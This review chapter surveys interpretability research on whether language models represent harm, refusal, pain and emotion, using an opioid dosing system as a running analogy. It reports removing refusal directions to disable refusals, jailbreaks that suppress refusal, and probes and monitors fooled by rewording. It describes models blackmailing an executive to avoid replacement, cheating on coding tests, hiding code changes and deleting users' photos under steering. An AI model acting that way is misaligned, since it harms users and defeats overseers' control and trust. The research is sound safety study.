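The information a dosing system needs to protect patients is largely the same information that could make it dangerous. To keep doses safe, it needs information about how much opioid stops a patient's breathing. Its designers therefore can't remove that information to guard against a sign error in the system's pain estimate, but they can put a fixed dose limit in a separate device that doesn't use the estimate. If the sign were reversed, the system could still leave patients in agony, but the limit would prevent many of the overdoses.

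## Do language models encode harm separately from refusing?

When developers train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, they reward refusal as a behavioural proxy for preventing harm. The chatbot may also have learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If it refuses because of that distinction, it has something closer to what the functional view requires. Researchers have looked for such a distinction in open models, whose activations anyone can inspect. In their experiments, "harmful" describes requests involving defamation, malware and hate speech as well as injury, so the results bear only indirectly on suffering and death.

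### A direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models. At every layer, and at several positions after the instruction, they subtracted each model's average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones. Each subtraction gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked how yoga benefits physical health, one model refused to answer, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

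Answers like this suggest that the direction may be the model's representation of harm, and later researchers often treated it as one. Arditi and colleagues were more careful, writing that its meaning was unclear and that it could stand for "harm" or "danger". Their comparison couldn't show whether the direction reflected what was in the request or only that the model was going to refuse it, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and accepted nearly all the harmless ones.

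### Two positions in the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two possibilities by using cases where a model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

They read the activations at two positions. A chat prompt consists of the user's instruction followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the last token of the instruction, the model has read the whole request. At the last token of the prompt, it is about to start its reply. At each position, the team located one cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to:

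| | End of the instruction | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful cluster | Accepted cluster |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless cluster | Refused cluster |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations clustered by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and by the model's decision to refuse or comply at the end of the prompt. They defined a harmfulness direction using the activations at the end of the instruction, by subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one. In Llama 2, this direction was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of about 0.1 between them.

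Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show whether the directions did different things. The team therefore designed a "reply inversion" test, which followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model was told to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. To report harm, the model had to use a word of agreement, even though refusals usually use words like "No".

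Zhao and colleagues asked a model whether requests were harmful. For a request about making a cake, it normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a dangerous request, it normally answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction, even though "No" meant that the request was harmless. The refusal direction therefore seems to promote words of refusal whatever the question is.

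The test is better evidence of separation than the low cosine. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, a paper on "concept cones", shows that two perpendicular directions can still affect each other when researchers intervene on one of them. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, it identifies cones of up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. A five-dimensional cone contains every combination

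*λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + λ₃v₃ + λ₄v₄ + λ₅v₅, with no λ below 0*

where the *v*s are perpendicular to each other. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety and refusing because a request is unclear. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The direction from 2024 is probably one of several ways to control the same behaviour.

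Later work confirms the difference between the two positions more firmly than the effect of steering. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, examined 15 models, using prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, they computed

*Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1*

where *π(A)* is the chance that a score read from A's activations is higher for a prompt A refused than for one A answered. If the scores depended only on the prompt, any pair that A's score ranked correctly would be ranked wrongly by B's, and Π would be 0. A direct measure of each model's plan to refuse gave 0.45 to 0.49. Scores from the end of the instruction were largely independent of the model's own decision, while those from the end of the prompt followed it.

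The steering result is less consistent. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the reply-inversion test. The harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in a Qwen model. In a Llama model, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that included random directions of the same size. So the evidence that models use this direction to judge harm is good for some models and weak for others.

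### Recognising harm and complying anyway

The harmful requests that the model accepted matter most for reliable avoidance. The model complied with them even though its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), which weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Models that the team had retrained to accept harmful requests also kept most of their harmfulness signal.

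In these cases the model has the representation, but it does not control what the model does. A dosing system with the same fault would predict that a dose will stop the patient's breathing and give it anyway. An inspector who relied on a probe would pass the system as safe.

The two signals are somewhat connected, since steering a model along the harmfulness direction also makes it refuse. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links them more closely, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability. It also reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals, so a model's recognition of harm may be easier to disrupt than the earlier results suggest.

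To investigate what refusal depends on in the language model OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the model's activations between 42 pairs of matched requests and measured how much of the difference in its responses moved with them. The swapped parts lay along directions that carry moral content. As the number of directions rose from one to 16, the share of the difference in moral judgments that moved with them rose from 5% to 66%. For refusal, the share levelled off at about 24%, roughly what swapping a single harm direction achieved. Refusal in this model thus seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to make little use of the rest of what the model has learned about right and wrong, although 42 pairs are too few to measure the gap precisely.

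The model's training history may explain this. The moral directions were nearly in their final form by the end of pretraining, when the model had only learned to predict text. The refusal direction hardly resembled anything from that stage, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its nearest precursor. Safety training seems to have added a refusal mechanism that is mostly unconnected to what the model had already learned. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's moral judgments.

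In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusals depended on broad moral content, and removing the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%. Developers therefore can't assume that refusal relates to recognizing harm in the same way in every model.

### The weights that produce harmful text

Producing harmful text is a separate ability again. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for it in the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They gave each weight *w* the score

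*I(w) = w × ∂L/∂w*

where *L* is low when the model is likely to produce a given harmful response. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the response less likely. From the weights with the most negative scores, they excluded those that mattered for ordinary tasks and set the rest to zero.

This affected only 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. The models then produced far less harmful text, even under strong jailbreaks. When the team also stopped the models from refusing, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of a usable answer. They mostly kept their general abilities, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

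The same weights contributed to several kinds of harmful output. Removing the weights identified from malware examples, for instance, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. These weights were easier to separate from ordinary abilities in models that had received safety training, and in OLMo-3 the separation grew during that training. So safety training changed more than whether the models refused.

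After the pruning, models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Orgad and colleagues found that models use largely different weights to produce, refuse, detect and explain harm. This partly answers the worry that a system which represents harm well must also be good at causing it. But retraining on harmful examples restored most of the lost ability to produce harm, so the underlying knowledge had survived. The answer also applies better to chatbots than to a dosing system, which needs no separate skill to cause harm.

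Training a model on bad advice in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others, an effect called "emergent misalignment". The revised paper finds that removing the compact set of weights behind harmful text does not prevent this effect, and that a different small set contributes to it. The abstract for the conference version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, had attributed the effect to the first set.

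### Harm or wording

Work on harmfulness directions assumes that the activations reflect harm and not just the phrasing of harmful requests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this with probes that classified requests as malicious or benign. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used in training, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of the requests in two unfamiliar malicious datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data.

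The team then replaced the dangerous content of malicious requests with harmless content but kept the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63–92% of these requests malicious. When the team rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The probes had apparently learned the style of test questions about harm. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40–80% of innocent questions such as how to "kill" a computer process.

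Such a probe has the same weakness as the pain index based on heartbeats, since the sign it detects can appear without the harm.

However, a model may represent harm better than a poor probe suggests. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were safe, they answered correctly at least 96% of the time, including on the malicious sets on which the probes had failed. The models must have used information that the probes missed. But these were the original requests, many of them blunt, so the result doesn't show how the models would judge harm that isn't apparent from the wording.

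The harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction has a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a monitor called Latent Guard, which flags a request if its activations lie closer to the harmful cluster. Latent Guard caught 75% of the harmful requests that used persuasion to get past one model, while a dedicated safety classifier caught 17.8%. But a monitor can catch more harmful requests just by flagging more requests overall, so Mishra and colleagues compared monitors at equal false-alarm rates, on requests they had reworded or framed persuasively. A classifier based on word frequencies ranked requests by harmfulness more accurately than the original Latent Guard in all 15 models.

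Signals from the end of the prompt detected 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals. But this gain tracked the models' decisions about whether to refuse, and part of it came from refusals in unusual words that the automatic count had missed. A monitor using these signals can't be relied on to detect a harmful request that the model is fully willing to answer. Signals from the end of the instruction were more independent of the models' decisions, but they detected fewer harmful requests than the refusals did.

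Other results are less negative. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes clearly outperform word counts on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) finds probes useful alongside other classifiers for detecting requests to misuse computers, but says distribution shift is a difficult problem for both. Language models probably carry some information about harm beyond the words in a prompt, but researchers can't yet extract it reliably in new situations.

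### Teaching refusals and teaching reasons

Training experiments address the question indirectly, through a model's behaviour. A model that learns only which requests to refuse may not behave well in cases unlike its training examples. Maini and colleagues' 2025 pretraining experiment suggested that learning why an action is wrong might help in such cases.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a more direct comparison. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained versions of it on different material:

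| Training material | Size (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

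Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Training on advice helped much more, even though the advice contained about a tenth as much text and never showed the AI itself facing such a choice. The model trained on advice also scored best overall on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

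Teaching reasons therefore generalised better than demonstrating the right choice, and Kutasov and colleagues think that doing both works best. The answers with reasoning were also better answers, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. When the team skipped the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate of harmful choices rose to 19%. The results also cover only behaviour, so they don't show that the trained models had a better representation of harm, or that they used one.

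Those principles are in Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave. An earlier version listed separate principles. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic explains its reasons because it thinks a model needs to understand them to exercise good judgment in new situations. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, since fixed rules can make behaviour more predictable. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

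*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), another Anthropic study, isolated the effect of reasons more clearly. Two models received identical training on which cheeses to prefer, but each had first been trained on documents that explained such preferences by a different value. Each model then applied the value in its documents to unrelated subjects such as art and transport. Since the cheese examples were the same, the explanations must have caused the difference.

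Explanations have not made models reliable. In a later follow-up, Anthropic describes agents in new simulated settings altering records and hiding a code change. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests what happens when later training rewards a model for breaking principles it has learned, in this case by answering harmful requests written in a particular style. Halfway through this training, models first trained on a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end the rates were about the same, and reminding the models of their constitution did not restore the refusals. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived ordinary reinforcement learning, so the greater danger may come from rewards that directly contradict what the model was taught.

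## What pain and emotion representations do inside language models

The harmfulness directions in chatbots respond to requests for malware as well as to requests that could get someone hurt. A representation of pain or fear comes closer to what the functional view requires, because it concerns how someone feels. But a dosing system has to represent the patient's pain, and representing its own pain might not help the patient. The representation also has to affect what the system chooses. In 2026 several teams looked for pain and emotion representations inside language models, and their results differ on whose feelings the models represent and whether those representations affect the models' choices.

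### Emotion vectors and the overdose test

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time. For each of 171 emotions, they had it write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed components that varied widely in emotionally neutral text. They call the resulting 171 directions emotion vectors.

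The vectors are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. Their main axis runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The team did not find this surprising, because a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same pattern.

A test with painkiller doses is more informative. In the prompt, a cheerful user has just taken some Tylenol (paracetamol), no longer feels any pain, and wants help getting more. The team changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. The model's early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the difference peaked just before the reply. The vector can't have been tracking the user's mood, which was the same in both versions. The model must have combined the number with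 the drug to infer that the user was in danger.

A system that counted only pain would get this case wrong, because the overdose has stopped the pain. The result is therefore encouraging for the functional view. However, the terror vector shows which emotion the model associates with the situation, without showing how much the model has predicted about what the drug will do. The test also only read the activations, so it doesn't show that the model's reply depended on them.

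### Whose emotion the model represents

Emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings differed from those expected in a reply. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing to worry about. Emotion vector readings at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to readings just before the reply (correlation 0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content well (correlation 0.87).

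The team also studied dialogues in which the two speakers felt different emotions. They found one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking, and a second, nearly perpendicular set for the emotion of the other speaker. Both sets stayed much the same when the AI and the human swapped places, and when the speakers were labeled only "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model can therefore represent someone else's emotion separately from the speaker's, but the team found no representation used only for the AI.

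The researchers also looked for a lasting mood, using a classifier trained to detect a character's emotions, including unexpressed ones. The classifier did much better than chance on its own test data. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the researchers doubted that it had found a lasting mood.

Pain seems to work differently from fear. Tagliabue and colleagues extracted a pain direction from each of 25 open models and tested it on pairs of sentences that had not been used to build it. The pain sentence scored higher on the direction than the control sentence 91–100% of the time, depending on the model. The direction worked about as well in models with two billion parameters as in models with 72 billion, and chat training made little difference. Models therefore probably learn the direction while learning to predict text.

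The direction looks distinct from fear and negative emotion, with cosines of only 0.12 and 0.21. The cosines are low partly because the team built the direction by subtracting an average that included fearful and angry sentences. When they compared every emotion with neutral sentences instead, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

To find out whose pain the direction represents, the team wrote 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted, threatened or manipulated the model. In others, the user was suffering, and the rest were neutral. The team read the activations just before the model's reply. In this table, 0 is the average conversation and 1 is one standard deviation above it:

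| | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| User's suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral conversation | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

In all 25 models, harm to the model scored higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did. Of the 21 kinds of conversation, the one in which the user had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone scored lowest, at −1.43. A hospital that used this direction to monitor pain would get lower readings from a patient describing a kidney stone than from one making small talk. The fear and negative-emotion directions would work better because they respond to the user's distress.

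Several controls show that the pain direction responds to more than wording. In similar directions built from simple word co-occurrence statistics, the gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering mostly disappeared. Kind remarks addressed to the model scored −0.03, so being spoken to directly doesn't explain the result. When users aimed the same insults at themselves instead of at the model, the scores fell by about 0.4 to 0.5.

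It is less clear that the direction represents the model's own pain. When the team swapped the roles, so that the AI delivered the insults and the user was about to reply, the gap remained in all 25 models. It also remained when they told the model that it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot. The direction may therefore track the pain of whoever speaks next, which would fit Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that emotion vectors follow the current speaker. Tagliabue and colleagues consider these tests inconclusive because they couldn't tell whether the models fully adopted the characters.

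### Preferences and painful choices

An accurate representation of emotion could still have no effect on choices. To test whether Claude's do, Sofroniew and colleagues described 64 activities to it and asked which it preferred in every possible pair. They converted the answers into Elo scores, the ratings used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

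Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, with a correlation of 0.71, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low, with a correlation of −0.74. The team then steered the model with one vector at a time while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard chess scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the vectors that best predicted preferences also changed them most.

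Among the steering experiments on Claude, this one comes closest to showing a representation with negative valence. But it doesn't show that the model prefers to avoid fraud because it represents the victims' suffering. The vectors may represent how the AI character would feel about the task, and adding "hostile" to an activity's description may make the activity itself seem hostile.

Other experiments use games in which a model can give up points to avoid pain or gain pleasure. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, used one that Keeling and colleagues had devised in 2024. The model chooses 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to maximise its points. In some versions, it is also told that it will feel pain if it chooses 3, or pleasure if it chooses 2. Keeling and colleagues had found that several models gave up points in such games, and that the trade-off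 depended on how intense the pain or pleasure was.

Bianco and Shiller ran the game on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

| Condition | Chose 2 | Chose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No pain or pleasure | 0% | 100% |
| 3 brings pain, rated from 1 to 10 | 99% | 0% |
| 3 brings pain, described in words | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 brings pleasure, rated from 1 to 10 | 98% | 1% |
| 2 brings pleasure, described in words | 0.25% | 99% |

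Gemma gave up a point to avoid pain almost every time, whether the pain was "extremely mild" or "excruciating", so it may have been following a rule such as "never choose pain". A dosing system that treated all pain this way would give a patient with a slight ache the same priority as one in agony. Gemma's choices about pleasure were even odder, because it nearly always accepted pleasure rated with a number and nearly always declined it when the prompt used words such as "intense".

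A probe trained on the model's first-layer activations perfectly distinguished the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored 0.741, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bianco and Shiller say the probe's success may therefore depend heavily on wording. Their word-count figure probably understates the problem, because every pain prompt contains "pain" and every pleasure prompt contains "pleasure", so counting those two words would separate the prompts perfectly. They also tested the probes on the same prompts used to fit them.

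Other probes recovered much of the pain's stated intensity, although the number Gemma chose hardly varied with it. The experiment gives no evidence that this information affected the choice.

Steering along the pain–pleasure direction or removing it had small effects. Bianco and Shiller measured the model's preference for 2 over 3 as the difference between their next-word scores. This was 1.25, which makes 2 about 3.5 times as likely as 3. Removing the direction at one layer lowered the difference to 1.125, or about 3.1 times as likely. Very strong steering towards pleasure raised it by 0.94, and very strong steering towards pain lowered it by 1.56. They studied only the first 16 of Gemma's 42 layers and often used few prompts, so the model may use information about pain somewhere they didn't look.

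The game also stipulates pain only for the model, so the result doesn't show whether Gemma would give up a point to spare someone else. A model trained on human writing could also avoid the painful option because people in stories do, without predicting any state of its own.

### Distress and harmful behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion vectors affect how Claude behaves under pressure. In one scenario, an AI assistant called Alex learns from company emails that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which Alex could use for blackmail. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

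Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical size of the model's activations, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0%. Adding the "calm" vector lowered the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

The results were similar in seven programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. It could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that only worked on the test cases. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against desperation to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its written reasoning.

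Subtracting a vector is closer to an ablation than adding one is. Subtracting the "desperate" vector reduced blackmail from 22% to 0%, which suggests that the vector's normal activation contributed to the behaviour. As further evidence, the vector was more active in the versions of the scenario that produced more blackmail. But subtraction can push a model past neutral into an unusual state, so it doesn't measure exactly how much the normal activation mattered.

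Steering the model towards sadness reduced blackmail, as did steering it towards happiness, so negative emotions did not always make its behaviour more harmful. Steering it away from nervousness increased blackmail, and the model became more confident and expressed fewer moral doubts. Something like nervousness may therefore help restrain the model, which is a small point in favour of giving a system negative states. When steered towards extreme anger, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage for blackmail.

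Steering with the pain direction had more destructive effects. Tagliabue and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 models, which are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, a choice between two buttons. They had first fine-tuned the models to stop answering that an AI has no feelings, so the exact rates may not apply to the released versions. This table shows how often the model with 32 billion parameters made each choice:

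| | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, not do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, not turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, not their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, not turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Give a false answer, not an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

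The photos were of the user's children, and the model gained nothing from deleting them. The model was still generally competent under steering. It correctly answered 138 of 200 factual questions, compared with 137 without steering, and 99.6% of simple two-option questions.

Further controls suggest that pain steering makes the model more likely to name the harmful option whatever the question, so its choices may not express a wish to hurt people, or any preference at all. The team asked the model which button would be better to press and which would be worse. Without steering, it always named the harmless button as better and the harmful one as worse. With pain steering, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, and it never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse.

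The models' choices weren't aimed at relief either. The paper's September title ended with "Act to Relieve It", but the October version dropped that claim. When a button was described as relieving the model's pain as well as deleting the photos, the steered model chose it 55% of the time instead of 75%. When relief had no downside, the steered model chose it 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model.

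Some of the effect is not specific to pain. On five buttons that combined relief with a harm, 22 of 100 random directions produced harmful choices at least as often as the pain direction did. The pain direction was more distinctive on four comparisons that promised no relief, where at most five random directions matched it. The effect also required a narrow range of steering strengths. Halving the strength changed most choices little, and raising it by half made the photo choice depend on which button came first.

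The most reassuring result comes from a test without steering. It used 140 conversations where the user manipulated, insulted or dismissed the model, since such conversations naturally activate the pain direction. The model chose the button that deleted the photos in 0 of 560 trials. Natural levels of activation were therefore not enough to produce this extreme choice, though the test doesn't rule out milder harm.

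These experiments partly support the worry that representing suffering adds danger. In both Claude and Qwen, amplifying a representation of distress led to serious misbehaviour. But that representation was of distress appropriate to the AI character or the next speaker. Neither experiment amplified a representation of the victim's suffering, so the worry about sign errors remains untested.

### Whether models act to end bad states

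If a negative state in a model discourages actions as pain does in animals, the model should avoid that state or try to end it. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that models try to end bad experiences when they can. But they might just be responding to the words in the conversation.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, designed an experiment to rule out this possibility. They built a direction from passages about good states, such as contentment, and bad ones, such as dread. Without steering, a model wrote short passages about visiting two zones with meaningless names. They then ran the same text through the model again, steering it along this direction only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

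The text was the same in every condition, and only the stored results of the model's earlier computations differed. In five of the seven models, positive steering still made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely. Stronger steering had a larger effect.

The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. It also appeared when the researchers asked the models to predict the choice of a third person who had been to neither zone. The models seem to have treated the zone as a bad place that anyone would want to avoid, not just as somewhere they had a bad time themselves.

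Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2, a tool to change its own steering. It regularly removed a negative state, and did so more often than it removed random directions. It showed no special tendency to give itself a positive state. Tagliabue and colleagues ran the same test on OLMo-2 with their pain direction. The model removed it on only 2–5% of turns, compared with 7–9% for random directions. In separate runs, the model had removed Berg and Kaiser's negative state on 21–35% of turns.

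Two directions that both sound like suffering can thus have opposite effects on whether a model tries to escape. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that their direction may resemble inescapable pain, which can make animals stop looking for a way out. Or it may simply overload the model's decision-making. Either way, a researcher who finds a direction that separates painful from painless sentences can't assume the model will avoid the state that direction represents.

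### How training gives a direction its influence

Reinforcement learning may connect a model's representation of good and bad to its behaviour. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models in a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. The models gained reward for reaching a ruler and lost it for reaching a card index, while a receipt was neutral. The researchers then extracted one direction for moves that led to the ruler and another for moves that led to the card index.

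The reward and punishment directions were nearly opposite, and they aligned with representations of emotion. According to the conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the punishment direction promoted words about failure. Steering along it made models report feeling bad, refuse requests, express uncertainty and keep going back over their work. Swapping the rewarded and punished emoji produced similar effects, so the choice of emoji did not cause the result.

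The directions also affected models that had never seen the maze, so training must have used something the models already had. Han and colleagues call it a functional welfare axis, where welfare means how well things are going relative to the system's goals. It tracked whether a model's answers to maths and general-knowledge questions were correct, even among answers given with similar confidence.

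This is promising for a developer who wants to attach negative valence to an outcome, because punishing the model for landing on a meaningless symbol, a card index, was enough to connect the symbol with a general representation of things going badly. But landing on the symbol caused no suffering. The representation concerns the model's own success, which could include a patient's pain only if training made that pain matter to the model's goals.

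*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) objects that this definition of welfare is too easy to satisfy. A model that represents itself as failing might cheat in desperation, but it might instead give up or become more cautious, so a low welfare reading does little to predict its behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues found that desperation increased blackmail while sadness reduced it, which supports the objection.

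Li and colleagues, who tested the effects of wind in a text maze, built on this work by asking what such a direction measures. They compared models that had landed on the same tile and received the same explicit message about their score. A direction fitted to messages with numbers kept 87% of its advantage over chance when tested on messages in words. But a direction fitted to cases with an advance warning kept only 24% in cases without a warning.

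The team then replaced the advance announcement in the record with its opposite, which reversed the direction's reading of the outcome, but swapping the later report of where the wind had carried the model changed little. So the direction partly reflects what the model was told beforehand. If a hospital used a similar direction to monitor pain, two patients in equal pain could get different readings because a doctor had predicted the pain in only one of them.

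Training in Han and colleagues' maze made the direction more useful. It added about 3% to what the researchers could explain about future reward before training, and about 38% afterwards. The model's reaction to bad news also became more dependent on the direction. Berg and Kaiser found a similar pattern in OLMo-2, where hidden valence hardly affected choices before chat training. The effect appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

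Together, these results suggest that a model can learn about good and bad states from text but start acting on them only through later training. The evidence is thin because Li and colleagues' comparison rests on one training run of a small model. The model also couldn't avoid the wind in their experiment, so they measured its reactions to bad news, not whether it would avoid a bad outcome when it could.

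Researchers have learned less from removing the pain direction. Tagliabue and colleagues found that removing it made no difference to how 24 of the 25 models answered hostile users. Even before the removal, these models had mostly agreed with the user or denied having feelings, so their answers contained little distress to reduce. The exception was a small Gemma model, which began to treat some of the hostility as a joke.

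### Another's suffering, one's own, and the weight of either

In Yoshida and Man's simulations, agents that could see their partner's hunger let the partner starve unless that hunger counted in their own reward. Similarly, a language model's fear and negative-emotion directions respond to a suffering user but may not make the model avoid causing suffering. Sofroniew and colleagues did link emotion vectors to Claude's preferences among tasks, including some that would hurt others, such as helping to defraud elderly people. But the vectors may represent the AI character's feelings about a task rather than the victims' suffering. In the experiments with zones and mazes, a bad choice would not have hurt anyone else.

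Making a model's own bad states matter to it would not make it reliably avoid causing suffering, though proposals for artificial vulnerability assume it might. Desperation made Claude more likely to blackmail someone to save itself. A dosing system that strongly disliked its own failures might hide an error instead of reporting it, leaving the patient worse off.

Berg and Kaiser's result is more hopeful, because the models used much the same information about a bad zone whether they or someone else had visited it. If a model has one general representation of badness, training it to avoid bad outcomes for itself might also affect how it treats other people. But the experiment measured where a model chose to go, and the model could not send someone else to the bad zone.

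Without steering, the larger Qwen models almost never chose to delete the user's photos. This could be because they represent the user's grief, or because they learned a habit of refusing destructive requests. Tagliabue and colleagues removed the fear and negative-emotion directions from their models and tested them on hostile users, but did not test whether the models would start deleting the photos.

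## Can a system trained on text represent suffering at all?

A direction that separates sentences about pain from other sentences shows that a language model has information about sentences. Even the pain directions that Tagliabue and colleagues built from word co-occurrence statistics ranked an unfamiliar pain sentence above a control 84–88% of the time, nearly as often as the language models' own directions did. A system could therefore learn which words go with "agony" without having anything inside it that refers to what a patient feels.

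If a language model's internal states can only be about text, the model can't meet the functional view's requirement to represent suffering. Philosophers and cognitive scientists discuss this as a problem of symbol grounding, which is how a symbol or internal state connects to the thing in the world it is about.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters. Someone who already spoke another language might eventually work some of it out, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts, but someone with no first language would go from entry to entry without ever finding out what anything meant.

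The same would happen with "pain". The standard medical definition begins with an unpleasant experience. A reader who looked up "unpleasant" might find "disagreeable", and then "not pleasing", but would only ever reach more words, never the experience itself. Someone who has burned a finger can understand the first definition without looking up the rest.

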